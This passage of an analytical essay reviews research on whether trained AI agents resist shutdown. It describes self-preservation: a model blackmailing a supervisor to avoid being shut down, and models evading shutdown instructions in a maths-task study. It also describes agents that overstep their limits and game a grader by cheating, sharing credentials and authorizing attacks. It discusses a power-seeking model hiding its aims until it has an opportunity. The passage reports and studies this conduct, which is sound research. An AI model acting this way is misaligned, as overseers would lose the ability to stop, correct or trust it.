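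The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more formal version. He considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. If six conditions hold, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects when the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it interfered with the button. A model with a trained aversion to interfering would fail that condition, so the proof wouldn't apply to it.

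Thorstad compares this with his dog, who wants to eat things he finds on walks but drops them when asked. A model could likewise prefer finishing a task to abandoning it, but still prefer to stop when told to.

RL could teach either preference. If some training episodes include an order to stop, ignoring it earns more reward when the grader checks only whether the task got done, and obeying it earns more when the grader gives full marks for stopping. If no episode includes such an order, the model's response to a shutdown has to come from something else it has learned. The fifth premise is therefore weaker than the fourth, because ordinary tasks are full of restrictions but rarely involve shutting the model down.

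The most striking evidence of self-continuation comes from constructed scenarios. In one experiment described in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, the model had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a model can act to avoid shutdown, but the experiment didn't vary how much training on long tasks the model had received, so it can't link the behaviour to such training.

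Thorstad examines a larger study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in more detail. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems, which the models fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that using the command again would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

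Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. An instruction to comply with a shutdown lowered resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% with an added instruction to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% with a statement that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

A Google DeepMind team then tested three leading models with further clarifications. Resistance disappeared when the prompt included instructions for complying, which were to keep using the command. It also disappeared when the prompt included the reason for the shutdown, which was that a more capable system was going to replace the model.

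That second result is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-continuation, because a model protecting itself should have resisted more when told it would be permanently replaced. The results fit better with models that had a task to finish and an unclear instruction about what to do instead. Grok 4's 67% is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because the prompt by then included an instruction to comply even if that meant leaving its task unfinished. Grok 4 may have given the original assignment more weight than the later instruction, and so persisted past a limit without any concern for its own survival.

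Thorstad adds that the resistance that survived clear instructions came mostly from one of the thirteen models, that the task involved no serious harm, and that one study of one task can't support a broad conclusion. The study also compared finished models, and the three that resisted most were the most capable, as one would expect if training on long tasks encouraged resistance. But those three differed from the other ten in many other ways.

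The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence against self-continuation, since several agents gave up their own runs to help others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an investigation Greenblatt took part in, describes agents recruiting "sacrificial" volunteers, who deliberately ended their runs so that the rest could learn how the scoring worked. One agent that considered ruining its own run for the others noted that its chance of success was probably near zero already and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Another canceled a planned experiment because it put too much of its own score at risk.

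Those agents were weighing their scores, and they seem to have valued continuing to run only as a means to a score. But ending a run is different from deleting a model, so an agent might accept the first and resist the second. Some agents also tried to make their projects outlast them. The agent that started the message board, for example, passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. A project like that could be hard to stop even if no agent resisted being switched off.

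### The same conduct from different motives

RL rewards what a model does, so it can't distinguish between motives that lead to the same behaviour in training. Suppose four models with different motives all carry on after setbacks and go around a restriction whenever the grader won't notice. They receive the same rewards, but they could respond very differently to an order to stop, as the table shows.

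| What drives the model | Likely response to an order to stop a task midway |
|---|---|
| Getting a high reward | Stops if it expects obedience to score well |
| Getting the task finished | Treats the order as another obstacle |
| A collection of habits that worked in training | Depends on which training situation the order resembles |
| Gaining power over the long term | Stops while resistance would spoil its later chances |

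The difference matters most when a model becomes more capable or enters a setting unlike its training. A model with only a collection of habits probably won't plan competently in an unfamiliar setting. A model that consistently pursued reward might find new ways to get it, including interfering with the people or programs that assign it. A model that aimed to gain power later could look like the best behaved of the four until it had a real opportunity to do so.

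METR's team looked for motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
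| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI system did the sorting, and the investigators didn't have time to check it carefully. All 100 agents had joined the attack, so readers can't tell from the figures how their motives differed from those of agents that stayed out. An agent's written reasoning also may not reveal what caused its behaviour. However, METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on this reasoning, which gives a model less incentive to disguise it.

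The agents' interest in scoring still stands out. According to OpenAI, most of them had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They kept working, in some cases for days, because they believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the extra work couldn't have improved their scores. An agent that cared only about producing the answer would have submitted it and stopped.

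Pursuit of reward alone doesn't explain the volunteers who gave up their own chances for others. OpenAI also found that agents took on goals from one another. One paused over an unauthorized attack, then another agent gave it a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Motives like these may not be fully formed at the end of training, and may develop as agents read each other's messages and reflect on their situation. A mixture of trained habits, some about graders and some about teamwork, explains the evidence better than any single aim.

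The Decoder reports that METR had already called for AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones to determine which motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced those motives. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident covered the agents' reasoning, but its agreed scope did not cover the origin of their behaviour in training.

Researchers could separate some of these motives by giving a model an impossible task and changing one fact at a time. They could tell it that nobody will score the attempt, that an honest report of failure will earn full marks, or that the user no longer needs the result. A model that pursues reward should give up in the first two cases. A model that wants to finish what it started may carry on in all three, and one that wants to be useful should stop in the third. These experiments would not expose a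 model seeking power over the long term, because a sufficiently capable one could recognize the test and respond as its developers hoped.
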